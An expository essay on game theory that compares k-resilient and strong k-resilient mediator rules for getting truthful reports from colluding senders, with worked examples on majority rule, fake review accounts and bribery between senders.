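# How a mediator can get truthful reports from agents who may collude: k-resilient and strong k-resilient mechanisms

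## The mediator's problem and what truthful implementation means

Information aggregation is the problem of reaching one decision from the reports of several informed people who each have a stake in it. For example, a shopping site turns product reviews into a recommendation, and a car buyer hears from both the seller and the technician who tested the car. Information aggregation is a problem in mechanism design, the part of economic theory that studies how to write rules so that self-interested people bring about a chosen result by following them. *Resilient Information Aggregation* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) describes a setting with a trusted mediator between the informed people and the decision maker. The mediator, which has no interests of its own, collects the reports, applies a fixed rule that everyone knows, and recommends an action.

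The reports are cheap talk. Sending them does not directly affect anyone's payoff or commit anyone to anything, and the mediator cannot check them. The mediator also has no money to reward good reports or fine bad ones. It controls only the rule, so the problem is to find rules under which the informed people want to tell the truth, even when some of them can agree on a lie beforehand.

### The game

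A number n of senders know something that a single receiver does not. Play runs as follows.

1. One of m possible states of the world comes up, with probabilities (the prior) that everyone knows in advance.
2. Every sender sees the state. The mediator and the receiver do not.
3. Each sender sends the mediator a message, without seeing the others' messages.
4. The mediator applies its rule, which may include a lottery, and recommends action 0 or action 1 to the receiver.
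5. The receiver chooses 0 or 1. The state and the action together fix everyone's payoff.

That all senders see the same state is a strong simplification, and senders who see different things need a richer model.

A mechanism is a plan for this game that specifies what each sender sends in each state, the mediator's rule, and how the receiver responds to each recommendation. The outcome of a mechanism is the map from each state to the chance of each action. Since there are only two actions, the numbers x1, ..., xm fully describe an outcome, where xi is the chance of action 0 in state i. A mechanism implements an outcome if it produces that outcome when everyone follows the plan.

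*Mediated Cheap Talk Design (with proofs)* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2022), an earlier paper on two senders, uses George Akerlof's "market for lemons" as an example. A product is good or bad with equal probability, the seller always wants a sale, and the customer wants to buy only if the product is good with probability at least 3/4. Let the product be a car, with state 1 the good car, state 2 the bad one, and action 1 "buy". Payoffs to the customer of 1 for buying a good car, −3 for buying a bad one and 0 for walking away fit the 3/4 threshold. The customer would ideally always buy the good car and never the bad one (x1 = 0, x2 = 1), while the dealer would like a sale in both states (x1 = x2 = 0).

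A mechanism is honest if its plan has every sender report the true state and the receiver do what the mediator recommends, though some of them may gain by departing from that plan. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if neither the receiver nor any sender gains by departing alone from the plan. Its messages need not be honest, since senders might use a private code or shade their reports in ways that the rule then corrects for. A truthful mechanism is both honest and incentive-compatible.

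### Why truthful mechanisms are enough

Messages could be numbers, essays or codes, so there is no limit to the mechanisms a designer might consider. The revelation principle lets the designer ignore nearly all of them, because a truthful mechanism can implement any outcome that an incentive-compatible mechanism implements. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) recalls that several economists found the principle independently in the late 1970s, building on work by Allan Gibbard and Robert Aumann.

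The proof starts from any incentive-compatible mechanism and builds a new one in which each sender names a state. The mediator works out the message each sender would have sent in the old mechanism if the named state were true, randomizing on the sender's behalf if the old strategy was random. It applies the old rule to those messages, works out how the receiver would have responded to the result, and recommends that response. If the senders are honest and the receiver follows the recommendation, the outcome is the same as before. If a sender could gain in the new mechanism by naming state 2 when the true state is 1, the same sender could have gained in the old one by sending the message meant for state 2. That is impossible because the old mechanism was incentive-compatible. The receiver cannot gain by disobeying either, because any way of disobeying the new recommendation was also available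 as a response to the old one.

The argument still holds when senders lie together. If a coalition reports false states in the new mechanism, its members could have sent the corresponding messages in the old one, with the same chance of each action and so the same payoff to every member. Any joint lie that benefits all of them, or only one, would have done so in the old mechanism too. The principle therefore holds for both k-resilience, which rules out joint lies by up to k senders from which every liar gains, and strong k-resilience, which rules out those from which at least one gains. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) proves the equivalence for a wider class of games, in which the players who report also act and coalition members pool what they know.

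The revelation principle can fail when a solution concept covers only some joint lies. Coalition-proofness, as Moreno and Wooders (1996) explain, covers only joint deviations that are themselves safe from further deviation by some of the deviators. Ray (1996), in *Coalition-proof correlated equilibrium*, found that the principle may then fail even with two players. A plausible reason is that the old mechanism may offer messages that the new one lacks. If one party could have used such a message to betray the other, a pact to lie that would have failed in the old mechanism can hold in the new one. The two resilience standards avoid this problem because they cover every joint lie, including those that the liars could not trust each other to carry out.

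### The receiver's test

In most games with a mediator, the same people both report and act. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies firms that tell a mediator their private costs or demand and receive price recommendations. The designer must then deter double deviations, in which a firm misreports and then disobeys its recommendation. In the setting considered here, senders never act and the receiver never reports, so the designer can check the senders' truthfulness and the receiver's obedience separately.

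An honest mechanism gives the receiver no reason to disobey if and only if the receiver's average payoff from it is at least as high as from always playing 0 and from always playing 1. The "only if" direction holds because a receiver who would do better with a constant action can ignore the mediator and play it.

For the other direction, let p1, ..., pm be the prior probabilities of the states, and let g1, ..., gm be what the receiver gains in each state from action 1 rather than action 0 (a negative number where 0 is better). A receiver who always plays 1 departs from the recommendations only when the mediator says 0. The change in expected payoff, compared with obeying, is

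D0 = p1·x1·g1 + ... + pm·xm·gm.

A receiver who always plays 0 departs only when the mediator says 1, and the change is

D1 = −[p1·(1 − x1)·g1 + ... + pm·(1 − xm)·gm].

Passing the test means that neither D0 nor D1 is positive. With two recommendations and two actions, the only other way to disobey is to always do the opposite of what the mediator recommends. That changes the payoff by D0 + D1, which cannot be positive either. Disobeying at random averages over these cases, so it cannot raise the payoff.

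In the car market, never buying gives the customer 0 and always buying gives −1, so the relevant comparison is with never buying. The customer does at least as well as that when 1 − x1 ≥ 3(1 − x2), meaning the customer must be at least three times as likely to buy a good car as a bad one. The outcome that meets this condition and is best for dealers is x1 = 0, x2 = 2/3. The customer then buys every good car and a third of the bad ones, for an average payoff of 0, the same as never buying.

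The shortcut of comparing obedience only with constant actions depends on having two actions. Suppose there are three equally likely states and three actions a, b and c, and the mediator recommends a in state 1, b in state 2 and c in state 3. Action c gives the receiver 10 in state 3, b gives 1 in states 1 and 2, and every other payoff is 0. Obeying gives a total of 11 over the three states, while always playing c gives 10 and always playing a or b gives less. Obeying therefore beats every constant action, but a receiver who hears "a" should play b, which gives 1 in state 1 instead of 0. With more than two actions, the designer has to check each recommendation against each alternative to it.

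### Majority rule and the single liar

Arieli and colleagues conclude that, with three or more senders who can only lie alone, a truthful mechanism can implement an outcome exactly when it passes the receiver's test. For any such outcome, the mediator finds the state that a majority of senders reported and recommends action 0 with the probability that the outcome assigns to that state. When all senders are honest, this implements the outcome. When one lies, at least two others still report the truth, so the majority is unchanged and the lie has no effect.

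The senders' preferences do not affect which outcomes the mediator can achieve. It can achieve the customer's ideal outcome even if all three senders are dealers who want every car sold, and it can achieve x1 = 0, x2 = 2/3 even if all three would hate to see a bad car sold.

With two senders, the mediator cannot tell which one is lying when they disagree. Suppose one is a dealer who always wants a sale and the other is a rival who never does. Let q be the chance of action 0 when the dealer reports "good" and the rival reports "bad". If the car is bad, the dealer is lying, and q must be at least x2 to make the lie unprofitable. If the car is good, the rival is lying, and q must be at most x1. So x2 ≤ x1. By the same reasoning, the opposite pair of reports gives x1 ≤ x2. So x1 and x2 must be equal, the recommendation carries no information, and the customer never buys. Adding a third sender,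 whatever that sender wants, is enough to restore every outcome that passes the receiver's test.

Preferences matter in much the same way without a mediator. In *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) study two fully informed senders who advise a decision-maker directly. They find that full revelation is impossible when the senders' biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions.

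### What kind of guarantee truth-telling is

The formal definition of a truthful mechanism in Arieli and colleagues' work does not require reporting the true state to be a dominant strategy, meaning a best choice whatever the others do, although they describe it that way informally. Take three dealers, a bad car, the outcome x1 = 0, x2 = 2/3, and majority rule. If one dealer says "good" and another says "bad", the third decides the majority, and by lying raises the chance of a sale from one third to certainty. Telling the truth is a best choice here only when the others also tell it. This makes it a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing their plan alone.

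The same rule also has a useless equilibrium, in which all three dealers say "good" whatever the car is like and the customer, expecting this, never buys. No dealer can change the outcome alone, and the customer is right to ignore the advice. Ambrus and Takahashi note that cheap talk always has such uninformative equilibria.

The revelation principle guarantees that the truthful mechanism has an equilibrium with the wanted outcome, but it does not rule out other equilibria with unwanted outcomes. Whitmeyer (2026) proved in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* that replacing any mechanism with a truthful one is harmless in every environment only if the designer judges each mechanism by its best equilibrium. In the paper's two-agent example, each agent cares only about matching the other's honesty, so both lying is as stable as both telling the truth. Truth becomes the only equilibrium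 if each agent is given one extra message that is better to send than any lie, but worse than the truth once lies are eliminated. No mechanism that only asks the agents for their information can do as well.

Whitmeyer also shows that a designer who can move money between agents can make truth-telling the only equilibrium at almost no cost. But his result assumes that agents' private information is independent, and in the present game all senders know the same thing and no money changes hands. Anyone who runs a truthful mechanism of this kind is therefore assuming that the senders expect honesty from one another. That may be reasonable when the mediator announces the honest plan and nobody has a reason to be the first to depart from it, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

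### Why collusion is the real test

Majority rule fails when the liars are the majority. If two of three dealers agree to call every car good, the customer hears "buy" every time, and those two dealers gain. The rule works against any coalition smaller than half the senders, because the truthful reports still outnumber the false ones.

Online, a coalition may easily reach half of the senders. Arieli and colleagues consider sites such as Reddit and Google, where the senders are reviewers whose interest in a product the reader cannot see. Reviewers can agree on a common story, and one person can also post from several accounts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. A single seller needs only eleven accounts to outnumber ten genuine reviewers. Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, face the same threat, and their designers already require them to withstand coordinated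 misconduct by a fraction of their users.

Coalitions in this theory contain only senders. Arieli and colleagues require that the receiver cannot gain by disobeying alone and that, with the mediator's rule and the receiver's obedience held fixed, no group of up to k senders has a profitable joint lie. The definition does not cover a pact between a sender and the receiver. Such pacts matter only when the outcome does not already give the receiver the best action in every state, because otherwise a sender has nothing useful to tell them. Under x1 = 0, x2 = 2/3, for example, a technician who dislikes seeing bad cars sold could privately tell the customer the state, and both would be better off. Such an outcome is safe only if the mediator is the receiver's sole source of advice.

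## Choosing the standard: k-resilient or strong k-resilient

When a coalition may include half the senders or more, the mediator needs a rule that removes the incentive to lie. But the same joint lie can benefit one member and hurt another, so the designer must first decide whether to rule out lies that benefit any member or only lies that benefit every member.

### The two definitions

Suppose that, in an honest mechanism, a coalition K of at most k senders changes its reports in some agreed way while everyone else keeps to the plan. Let di be the change in member i's expected payoff, which is positive if i gains. Arieli and colleagues use two standards, k-resilient and strong k-resilient.

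- A mechanism is k-resilient if, for every such K and every joint deviation, di ≤ 0 for some i in K. In words, at least one member does not gain.
- A mechanism is strong k-resilient if, for every such K and every joint deviation, di ≤ 0 for all i in K. In words, no member gains, whatever the others give up.

When k = 1, the two standards are the same because each coalition has only one member, and both are equivalent to Nash equilibrium. Both become more demanding as k grows.

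The senders know the state when they report, so di measures the gain in a given state. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2018; first appeared in 2008) also compares payoffs given what the coalition's members know.

With only two actions, these gains are easy to calculate. A sender's stake in a state, si, is the sender's payoff from the preferred action minus the payoff from the other one. If a joint lie raises the chance of action 0 by h, each member who prefers action 0 gains si·h and each member who prefers action 1 loses si·h. If the lie lowers that chance, the signs reverse. So two members who prefer different actions can never both gain in the same state.

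### A ladder of four standards

Two further standards fit between these, which gives a ladder of four. From most to least demanding, they are:

1. Strong k-resilience: no member gains.
2. The total-gain standard: the members' gains and losses never add up to more than zero.
3. The Pareto standard: no deviation helps one member and hurts none. Economists call a change of that kind a Pareto improvement.
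4. k-resilience: no deviation helps every member.

Each standard implies the next. If no di is positive, their sum is not positive. If the sum is never positive, no deviation can help one member without hurting another, because such a deviation would make the sum positive. The Pareto standard excludes these deviations, including any that help every member, so a rule that meets it is k-resilient.

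The converse implications do not hold. Suppose a pair of senders has only one possible joint lie. The table shows which standards are still met, depending on how the lie affects each sender.

| Gains of the two members | Strong k-resilience | Total-gain | Pareto | k-resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and −3 | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| +5 and −0.5 | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| +5 and 0 | fails | fails | fails | holds |
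| +1 and +1 | fails | fails | fails | fails |

A game in Halpern (2008), *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, fits the last row. Everyone gets 1 if all players choose 0. If exactly two players choose 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing. No one gains by switching to 1 alone, but any two players gain by switching together.

The Pareto standard differs from k-resilience only when some coalition member neither gains nor loses. In the mediator's game, a lie that changes the chance of action 0 affects every sender who has a stake in the action, so the two standards are the same if every sender has a stake in every state. They differ when some senders are indifferent, such as a reviewer who will post a false report as a favour to a friend.

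In other settings the difference can be very large. In *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied rules that divide goods according to people's reported preferences. They calculated the largest factor by which a coalition of c people can raise its members' payoffs by lying. One measure is the gain of the member who gains most, counting only lies that leave no member worse off, which matches the Pareto standard. The other is the gain of the member who gains least, which matches k-resilience.

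Under Round-Robin, where people take turns picking an item, the coalition member who gains least can multiply their payoff by at most c + 1, but the gain of the member who gains most has no limit once c is 2 or more. For example, Ben picks first from a painting and a vase that he likes equally, and would normally take the painting. Ann values the painting at 100 and the vase at 1. If Ben takes the vase instead, he loses nothing and Ann gets a hundred times as much.

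Maximum Nash Welfare divides goods to maximize the product of everyone's payoffs. Under this rule, the member who gains most from a coalition of c agents can multiply their payoff by up to c + 1, while the member who gains least can never more than double theirs, however large the coalition. The two rules look equally good against a lone liar, who can at most double their payoff under either.

### Example A: a lie that pays one member and costs another

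Example A has four senders and two equally likely states. The receiver earns 1 for taking action 1 in state 1 or action 0 in state 2, and 0 otherwise. In the car market, state 1 means the car is good and action 1 means buying it. Sender 1 is a rival who never wants a sale, sender 4 is a dealer who always wants one, and senders 2 and 3 are technicians with the same payoffs as the customer. Each sender gets their stake if the receiver takes the action they prefer, and 0 otherwise.

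| | Preferred action and stake in state 1 | Preferred action and stake in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender 1 | action 0, stake 10 | action 0, stake 1 |
| Senders 2 and 3 | action 1, stake 1 each | action 0, stake 1 each |
| Sender 4 | action 1, stake 1 | action 1, stake 10 |

The mediator follows the majority and tosses a coin if the reports split two against two. If everyone is honest, the receiver always takes the right action.

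Now suppose the state is 1, and senders 1 and 4 both report state 2. The reports are tied, so the chance of action 0 rises from 0 to 1/2. Sender 1's expected payoff rises from 0 to 5, while sender 4's and the receiver's each fall from 1 to 0.5.

One member gains, so the rule is not strong 2-resilient. The pair's total rises by 4.5, so the rule also fails the total-gain standard. But it meets the Pareto standard and is k-resilient, even for k = 4. In state 1 only sender 1 wants action 0 and cannot change the majority alone, so any coalition that changes the outcome includes someone who is worse off as a result. The same holds for sender 4 in state 2.

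Without a payment, sender 4 would lose 0.5 by lying. If sender 1 pays sender 4 one unit for the lie, sender 1 is still 4 better off and sender 4 is now 0.5 better off. Whenever a coalition's total payoff rises, its members can share the increase through payments so that all of them gain. Conversely, if all of them gain after the payments, the total must have risen, because payments within a coalition cancel out. The total-gain standard is therefore equivalent to k-resilience when senders can pay one another.

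Senders 1 and 4 can also collude without exchanging money if they agree to lie before they see the state. In state 2 their positions are reversed, so when both lie, sender 4 gains 5 and sender 1 loses 0.5. If they agree to lie in both states, each expects to gain (5 − 0.5)/2 = 2.25. Majority rule in Example A fails all four standards when gains are measured before the state is known.

*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han and Tao, 2025) defines an equilibrium for each way of measuring gains. In the first, coalition members judge a plan by its average payoff before they receive their private information. In the second, they follow a plan only if it leaves no member worse off, whatever that information turns out to be. Han and Tao prove that a mechanism that is safe by the first measure is also safe by the second, and Example A shows that the converse can fail.

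The timing of the pact makes no difference to strong k-resilience or to the total-gain standard. If one member gains on average, that member gains in at least one state, and the coalition could lie only in that state. The same is true of the total gain. For k-resilience and the Pareto standard, a designer who expects binding pacts made in advance should average gains over states. Gains below are measured state by state unless stated otherwise.

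### Pacts that members would break

When state 1 comes up, sender 4 does better by breaking the pact with sender 1. If sender 4 tells the truth while sender 1 lies, the reports are three to one, the receiver takes action 1, and sender 4 gets 1 instead of 0.5. So the pact works only if something binds the two senders to it.

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, argued that when people can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments, any meaningful agreement between them must be self-enforcing. Their coalition-proof equilibrium therefore ignores pacts that are not self-enforcing.

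In Moreno and Wooders' definition of stability, any deviation by one player alone is self-enforcing. A larger coalition's deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it has a further self-enforcing deviation that makes its own members better off.

A Prisoners' Dilemma illustrates the difference between resilience and coalition-proofness. Each player gets 0 if both defect and 1 if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Mutual defection is not 2-resilient, because both players gain by switching to cooperation together. It is coalition-proof, because once both cooperate, each gains by going back to defection.

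*Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) uses a simpler test of stability, in which a coalition's pact is stable if no single member can gain by breaking it. In the paper's example, three pirates share 300 coins equally. Two of them can agree to take 150 each, so equal sharing is not 2-resilient. Now suppose either of the two can also betray the other and take all 300. Since either would do so, their pact is unstable and no longer threatens equal sharing.

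The two dealers from the previous section, who agree to call every car good, both want the sale, and neither gains by going back to the truth. Coalition-proofness therefore gives the designer no reason to ignore their pact. It lets the designer ignore only pacts that some member would want to break, and doing so is safe only if the members cannot bind themselves to the pact. The revelation principle can also fail under coalition-proofness, as noted earlier. With the two resilience standards, the designer doesn't need to know how well the members can hold each other to a promise.

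### Members who gain without lying

A coalition may include members who report truthfully. This makes no difference to k-resilience, because if every member gains, the liars gain too, and they alone form a smaller coalition that violates the standard.

In a strong k-resilient mechanism, no group of up to k − 1 liars can help any sender, inside or outside the group. Let L be such a group and j any sender outside it. Together they form a coalition of at most k senders in which j happens to tell the truth, so j cannot gain. The liars cannot gain either, because L is itself a coalition of fewer than k senders.

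In Example A, suppose senders 2 and 3 both report state 2 when the state is 1. The reports are tied, and sender 1, who told the truth, gains 5, while senders 2 and 3 lose 0.5 each. Sender 1 may have paid them, threatened them or taken over their accounts, and sender 1's own report doesn't reveal this. Arieli and colleagues' definition covers this case, but the test in their proof for the strong standard counts only senders whose reports change, so a rule can pass that test and still let a truthful member of the coalition gain.

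The requirement is even stricter when senders disagree. Suppose that in some state one sender wants action 0 and another wants action 1. If k − 1 liars could raise the chance of action 0, they would help the first sender, and if they could lower it, they would help the second. So k − 1 liars must not be able to change that chance at all. In Example A, senders 1 and 4 disagree in both states, so a strong 3-resilient rule must give the same result after any two lies as after none.

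This comes close to a separate requirement that Abraham and colleagues call t-immunity, under which no group of up to t deviators can hurt anyone else. Resilience alone doesn't guarantee this, as Halpern shows with a group of bargainers. If everyone stays, each gets 2. If some leave, they get 1 and those who stay get 0. No group gains by leaving, so everyone staying is k-resilient for every k, yet one person who leaves unexpectedly reduces everyone else's payoff from 2 to 0.

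### The same names for different standards

The term "k-resilient" has changed meaning. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) used it to mean that no member of a colluding group gains, which is now called strong k-resilience. Two years later, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern separated the two standards. They traced the weaker one to Robert Aumann's 1959 work and called their own version "strongly" resilient.

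Authors who start from the 2006 definition still use "k-resilient" in the old sense. For example, *m-Stability* (Biçer, Yıldız and Küpçü, 2023) calls the strong standard "k-resiliency" and criticises it as too strict.

The word "strong" also has different meanings in different papers. Aumann's strong Nash equilibrium, as Geffner and Tennenholtz define it, rules out only deviations that benefit every member of the coalition, so it is k-resilience with no limit on coalition size. Han and Tao's "k-strong" equilibrium is the Pareto standard, although in their introduction they describe deviations from which every member gains. Bu (2016), in *Joint misrepresentation with bribes*, calls a rule "strongly group strategy-proof" if no group can gain by lying together and making payments among its members, which is close to the total-gain standard.

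The quantifiers in the formal definitions can also mislead, because papers use them in opposite ways. Arieli and colleagues require that the plan pay at least as much as any deviation "for some" member in k-resilience and "for all" members in the strong version. The 2008 definitions instead rule out deviations that pay more "for all" members in k-resilience and "for some" member in the strong version. The final 2008 definition, which also lets coalition members talk to one another, uses "for some" for both standards. This looks like a mistake, since the paper's earlier definitions distinguish the two. One way to identify a paper's standard is to test its formal definition on the pairs of gains from the table above.

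### The case for the strong standard

The 2006 paper by Abraham and colleagues gives three ways a coalition can act together even though only one member gains. That member may take over the other players' computers, threaten them, or gain enough to pay them.

Hijacking is the clearest case for requiring strong k-resilience. If sender 1 in Example A takes over sender 2's account, sender 1 can use both accounts to force a tie in state 1 and gain 5. Sender 2 loses 0.5, so this does not violate k-resilience. But that loss does not deter the manipulation, because sender 2 has no control over the account.

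Fake accounts raise a similar problem. If the designer knows that one person runs several accounts, the designer can treat each one as a sender with its owner's preferences. All the accounts then gain when the owner does, so k-resilience covers the case. But if the designer mistakes a fake account for an independent reviewer who sides with customers, the coalition will appear to include someone who loses, and k-resilience may not rule out the deviation. The strong standard doesn't depend on identifying fake accounts correctly, because it rules out any joint deviation that benefits even one member.

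The 2006 paper also uses the strong standard for a mathematical reason. It proves that certain mechanisms exist, and such a result is stronger if the mechanism meets a harder test. An impossibility result is stronger under the weaker standard, because it rules out more. For example, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern describe games with a mediator that have a strong k-resilient equilibrium, and show that the players cannot reproduce it by talking among themselves, even if the new equilibrium only has to be k-resilient.

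Moreno and Wooders object to counting deviations that help only some members of a coalition, because such a coalition has no clear incentive to form. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern partly concede this in a footnote to their 2006 paper, noting that everyone in the coalition would do better in a model that included the threats or payments behind the deviation. They accept that a designer could therefore write those threats and payments into the payoffs and use k-resilience, but say that working with the strong standard directly is sometimes more convenient. That seems a fair defence when the designer cannot list the threats and bribes that might occur.

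### Does it reject safe mechanisms?

Biçer and colleagues argue that the strong standard rejects mechanisms that are secure. In their example, Alice and Bob each get 5 if both are honest. If only Bob deviates, Alice gets 7 and Bob gets 2, and if only Alice deviates, the payoffs are reversed. If both deviate, each gets 4. Honesty is each player's best choice whatever the other does. But the mechanism is not strong 2-resilient, because Alice gains 2 when Bob alone deviates, even though her gain is too small to make up for Bob's loss of 3.

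They also think that the Pareto standard is too lenient. If Alice's 7 becomes 10 and everything else stays the same, no deviation helps one player without hurting the other, so the mechanism meets the standard. But Alice can now offer Bob 4 to deviate, which leaves each with 6 instead of 5.

They propose ℓ-repellence, which requires that no coalition of up to ℓ members can raise its total payoff. The first mechanism meets this standard, but the second does not. They argue that the standard suits online systems because smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out payments automatically, can now enforce deals among coalition members.

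In the mediator's game, a contract of this kind could be settled from a public record of the receiver's action, without access to the reports. In state 1 of Example A, sender 1 could promise sender 4 a payment of 3 if the receiver takes action 0. If sender 4 lies along with sender 1, the coin toss gives sender 4 an expected 0.5 from the action and 1.5 from the contract, a total of 2, compared with 1 from telling the truth. Sender 1 expects 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, compared with 0 when both are honest.

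The total-gain standard deals with bribes exactly, because bribes have to come out of the coalition's gains. Threats and hijacking don't have to be funded from those gains. In the first game, Alice could threaten Bob with a loss greater than 3, and she would lose nothing if he gave in. If she controls Bob's computer, his loss does not matter to her. Biçer and colleagues answer that coalition members act in their own interest, so neither would accept the loss.

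One version of the standard allows for t players who behave arbitrarily, but it does not remove the motive for hijacking. It compares a coalition's payoffs from honesty and from deviating, assuming the same behavior by the arbitrary players in both cases. If Bob's computer deviates regardless, Alice gets 7 by staying honest and 4 by deviating, so the game meets this standard. But she would get only 5 without the hijacking, so she still gains from it.

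But the strong standard leaves out the cost of hijacking. If breaking into Bob's computer costs Alice more than 2, the first mechanism is safe. A designer could allow for such costs by ignoring gains below a small amount ε, as Abraham, Dolev and Halpern do for the weaker standard.

The two standards also differ in how much the designer must know. In the mediator's game, whether a sender gains from a lie in a given state depends only on which action that sender prefers in that state, but the coalition's total payoff also depends on the size of the stakes. If sender 1's stake in state 1 were 0.5 instead of 10, sender 1 would gain only 0.25 from the joint lie with sender 4, who would lose 0.5, so their total payoff would fall.

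If the designer cannot limit the stakes, the total-gain standard is no easier to meet than strong k-resilience, because a rule that meets it for all possible stakes must be strong k-resilient. If a joint lie benefited even one member of a coalition, that member's stake could be large enough for the gain to outweigh the other members' losses.

The total-gain standard is most useful where the designer sets the payoffs, as in the fixed-reward cloud-computing contracts that Biçer and colleagues analyse. The operator of a review site rarely knows how much a sale is worth to the people who post there. If bribes are a concern, the operator has to either meet the strong standard, which fewer outcomes satisfy, or find a limit on how much a false review could be worth.

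## Testing a given mediator rule against coalitions

A mediator's rule specifies the probability of recommending action 0 for every possible set of reports. Let f(1, 1, 2, 2) be that probability when senders 1 and 2 report state 1 and senders 3 and 4 report state 2. If everyone is honest, the mediator uses only the entries in which all senders report the same state, such as f(1, 1, 1, 1) = x1 and f(2, 2, 2, 2) = x2. The receiver's test depends only on those entries, so a designer can change the response to split reports without repeating that test. The other entries determine what a coalition gets by lying.

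### The procedure

A designer can check a rule against coalitions of up to k senders as follows.

1. Take one state w as the true state, and write down which action each sender prefers in it.
2. Pick a set of at most k liars and a false state for each of them to report. Everyone else reports w.
3. Look up the chance of action 0 for these reports and subtract xw. Call the difference h.
4. If h is positive, senders who prefer action 0 gain and senders who prefer action 1 lose. If h is negative, the signs reverse.
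5. The rule fails k-resilience if every liar gains. It fails strong k-resilience if any member of the coalition gains.
6. Repeat for every other joint lie and every other state.

Because there are only two actions, each case in the k-resilience test reduces to at most one inequality. If all the liars prefer action 0 in state w, their lie must not raise the chance of action 0, so f must be at most xw. If they all prefer action 1, f must be at least xw. If the liars disagree, or one of them is indifferent, they cannot all gain, so there is nothing to check. Arieli and colleagues prove in their Lemma 2 that an honest mechanism is k-resilient for the senders if and only if all these inequalities hold. Their running text reverses one of the inequalities, but the definition just below it is correct.

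A coalition could also choose its lie by lottery, but the designer does not need to check lotteries separately. A lottery changes the chance of action 0 by the average of the changes from its possible lies. If that average is positive, at least one of those lies raises the chance on its own, and the procedure already checks that lie.

Under the strong standard, the test depends on how many senders lie. If exactly k lie, the rule fails if any liar gains. If fewer than k lie, the coalition can also include any truthful sender, so the rule fails if any sender gains.

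In Example A, the k-resilience test is very easy to pass. The honest outcome is x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. In state 1 a lie can only raise the chance of action 0, which only sender 1 wants. In state 2 a lie can only lower it, which only sender 4 wants. That leaves two conditions, f(2, 1, 1, 1) = 0 and f(2, 2, 2, 1) = 1, which are the same for every k. The honest outcome fixes two of the rule's sixteen entries and these conditions fix two more, so the designer can choose the other twelve freely. For example, the mediator could recommend against buying whenever sender 2 is the only one to call the car bad. One mistake by that technician would then make the customer miss a good car, but the rule would still be k-resilient for every k.

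### How many cases there are

With n senders and m states, the number of joint lies to check in each state is the sum of C(n, j)(m − 1)^j for j from 1 to k, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j liars. For four senders, two states and k = 2, this is 4 + 6 = 10 per state. For twenty senders, two states and k = 10, it is 616,665 per state. With five states instead of two, the total over all states is more than a trillion.

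Most rules that people would use have structure that shortens the test. If the mediator only counts reports and there are two states, the result depends on how many senders lie, not on which ones. Suppose *a* senders prefer action 0 in state *w* and *b* senders prefer action 1. The designer checks that up to *a* liars (or *k*, if that is smaller) cannot raise the chance of action 0, and that up to *b* liars (or *k*) cannot lower it. With twenty senders and *k* = 10, this means checking at most ten possible numbers of liars in each state.

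For arbitrary rules there may be no such shortcut. Suppose that all n senders want action 0, that honesty gives action 1, and that k = n. The designer then has to check whether any combination of reports makes the mediator recommend action 0. If the rule is a complicated logical formula, this is the satisfiability problem, which has no known fast method.

Checking for profitable coalitions is hard in other games too. *Coordination Games on Graphs* (2015) studies players on a network who want to match their neighbours' choices. It shows that deciding whether a given set of choices survives deviations by groups of up to k is co-NP-complete. A profitable coalition is quick to verify once found, but there is no known fast way to confirm in every case that none exists. A mediator who wants others to be able to check the rule therefore has a reason to keep it simple.

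### Majority rule with fewer than half lying

Majority rule needs no case-by-case check when k is below n/2, because the truthful reports outnumber the false ones. Every h is therefore zero, and nobody gains or loses. The rule meets both resilience standards, as well as the total-gain and Pareto standards that fall between them.

This guarantee holds regardless of what the senders want, how large their stakes are, how likely each state is, or when the coalition forms. It also holds however the mediator handles reports with no majority, because those can arise only when at least half the senders lie. It covers one liar among three or four senders, two among five or six, and five among eleven or twelve, so adding one sender to an odd number doesn't increase the number of liars covered.

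Majority rule also protects against senders whose motives the designer does not understand. Abraham and colleagues call an equilibrium (k, t)-robust if up to t players who behave arbitrarily cannot hurt anyone else, and no coalition of up to k others can gain, even with the help of those t. Majority rule achieves this when k + t is below n/2. With eleven senders, it can handle three colluders and two others who misread the question.

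### Majority rule with a coin toss on ties

In Example A, one liar cannot affect the result, but any two liars are half the senders, so the guarantee no longer applies. Two liars produce a tie, and the coin toss changes the probability of action 0 from 0 to 1/2 in state 1 and from 1 to 1/2 in state 2. The table shows the gains for every pair, with the lower-numbered sender first.

| Senders who lie | State 1 | State 2 | Average if they lie in both |
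|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2 or 3 | +5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | +2.25, −0.5 |
| 1 and 4 | +5, −0.5 | −0.5, +5 | +2.25, +2.25 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| 2 or 3 with 4 | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, +5 | −0.5, +2.25 |

No entry in the two state columns has two positive numbers, so the rule is 2-resilient when the designer tests each state separately. It is not strong 2-resilient, because six of the twelve entries contain a positive number. In state 1 these are the three pairs that include sender 1, and in state 2 they are the three pairs that include sender 4.

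### Following one sender

Another possible rule for Example A is to act on sender 2's report and ignore the others. Only a coalition that includes sender 2 can then change the outcome. Sender 2 is a technician who wants the right action in both states, and honest reporting already guarantees it. Any lie that changes the outcome therefore hurts sender 2, so the rule is k-resilient for every k.

Dictatorships in voting resist collusion for the same reason. A voting rule is *group strategy-proof* if no group of voters can change its ballots so that every member gains. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) explains that every dictatorship is group strategy-proof, because a coalition that changes the outcome must include the dictator, who already gets their first choice.

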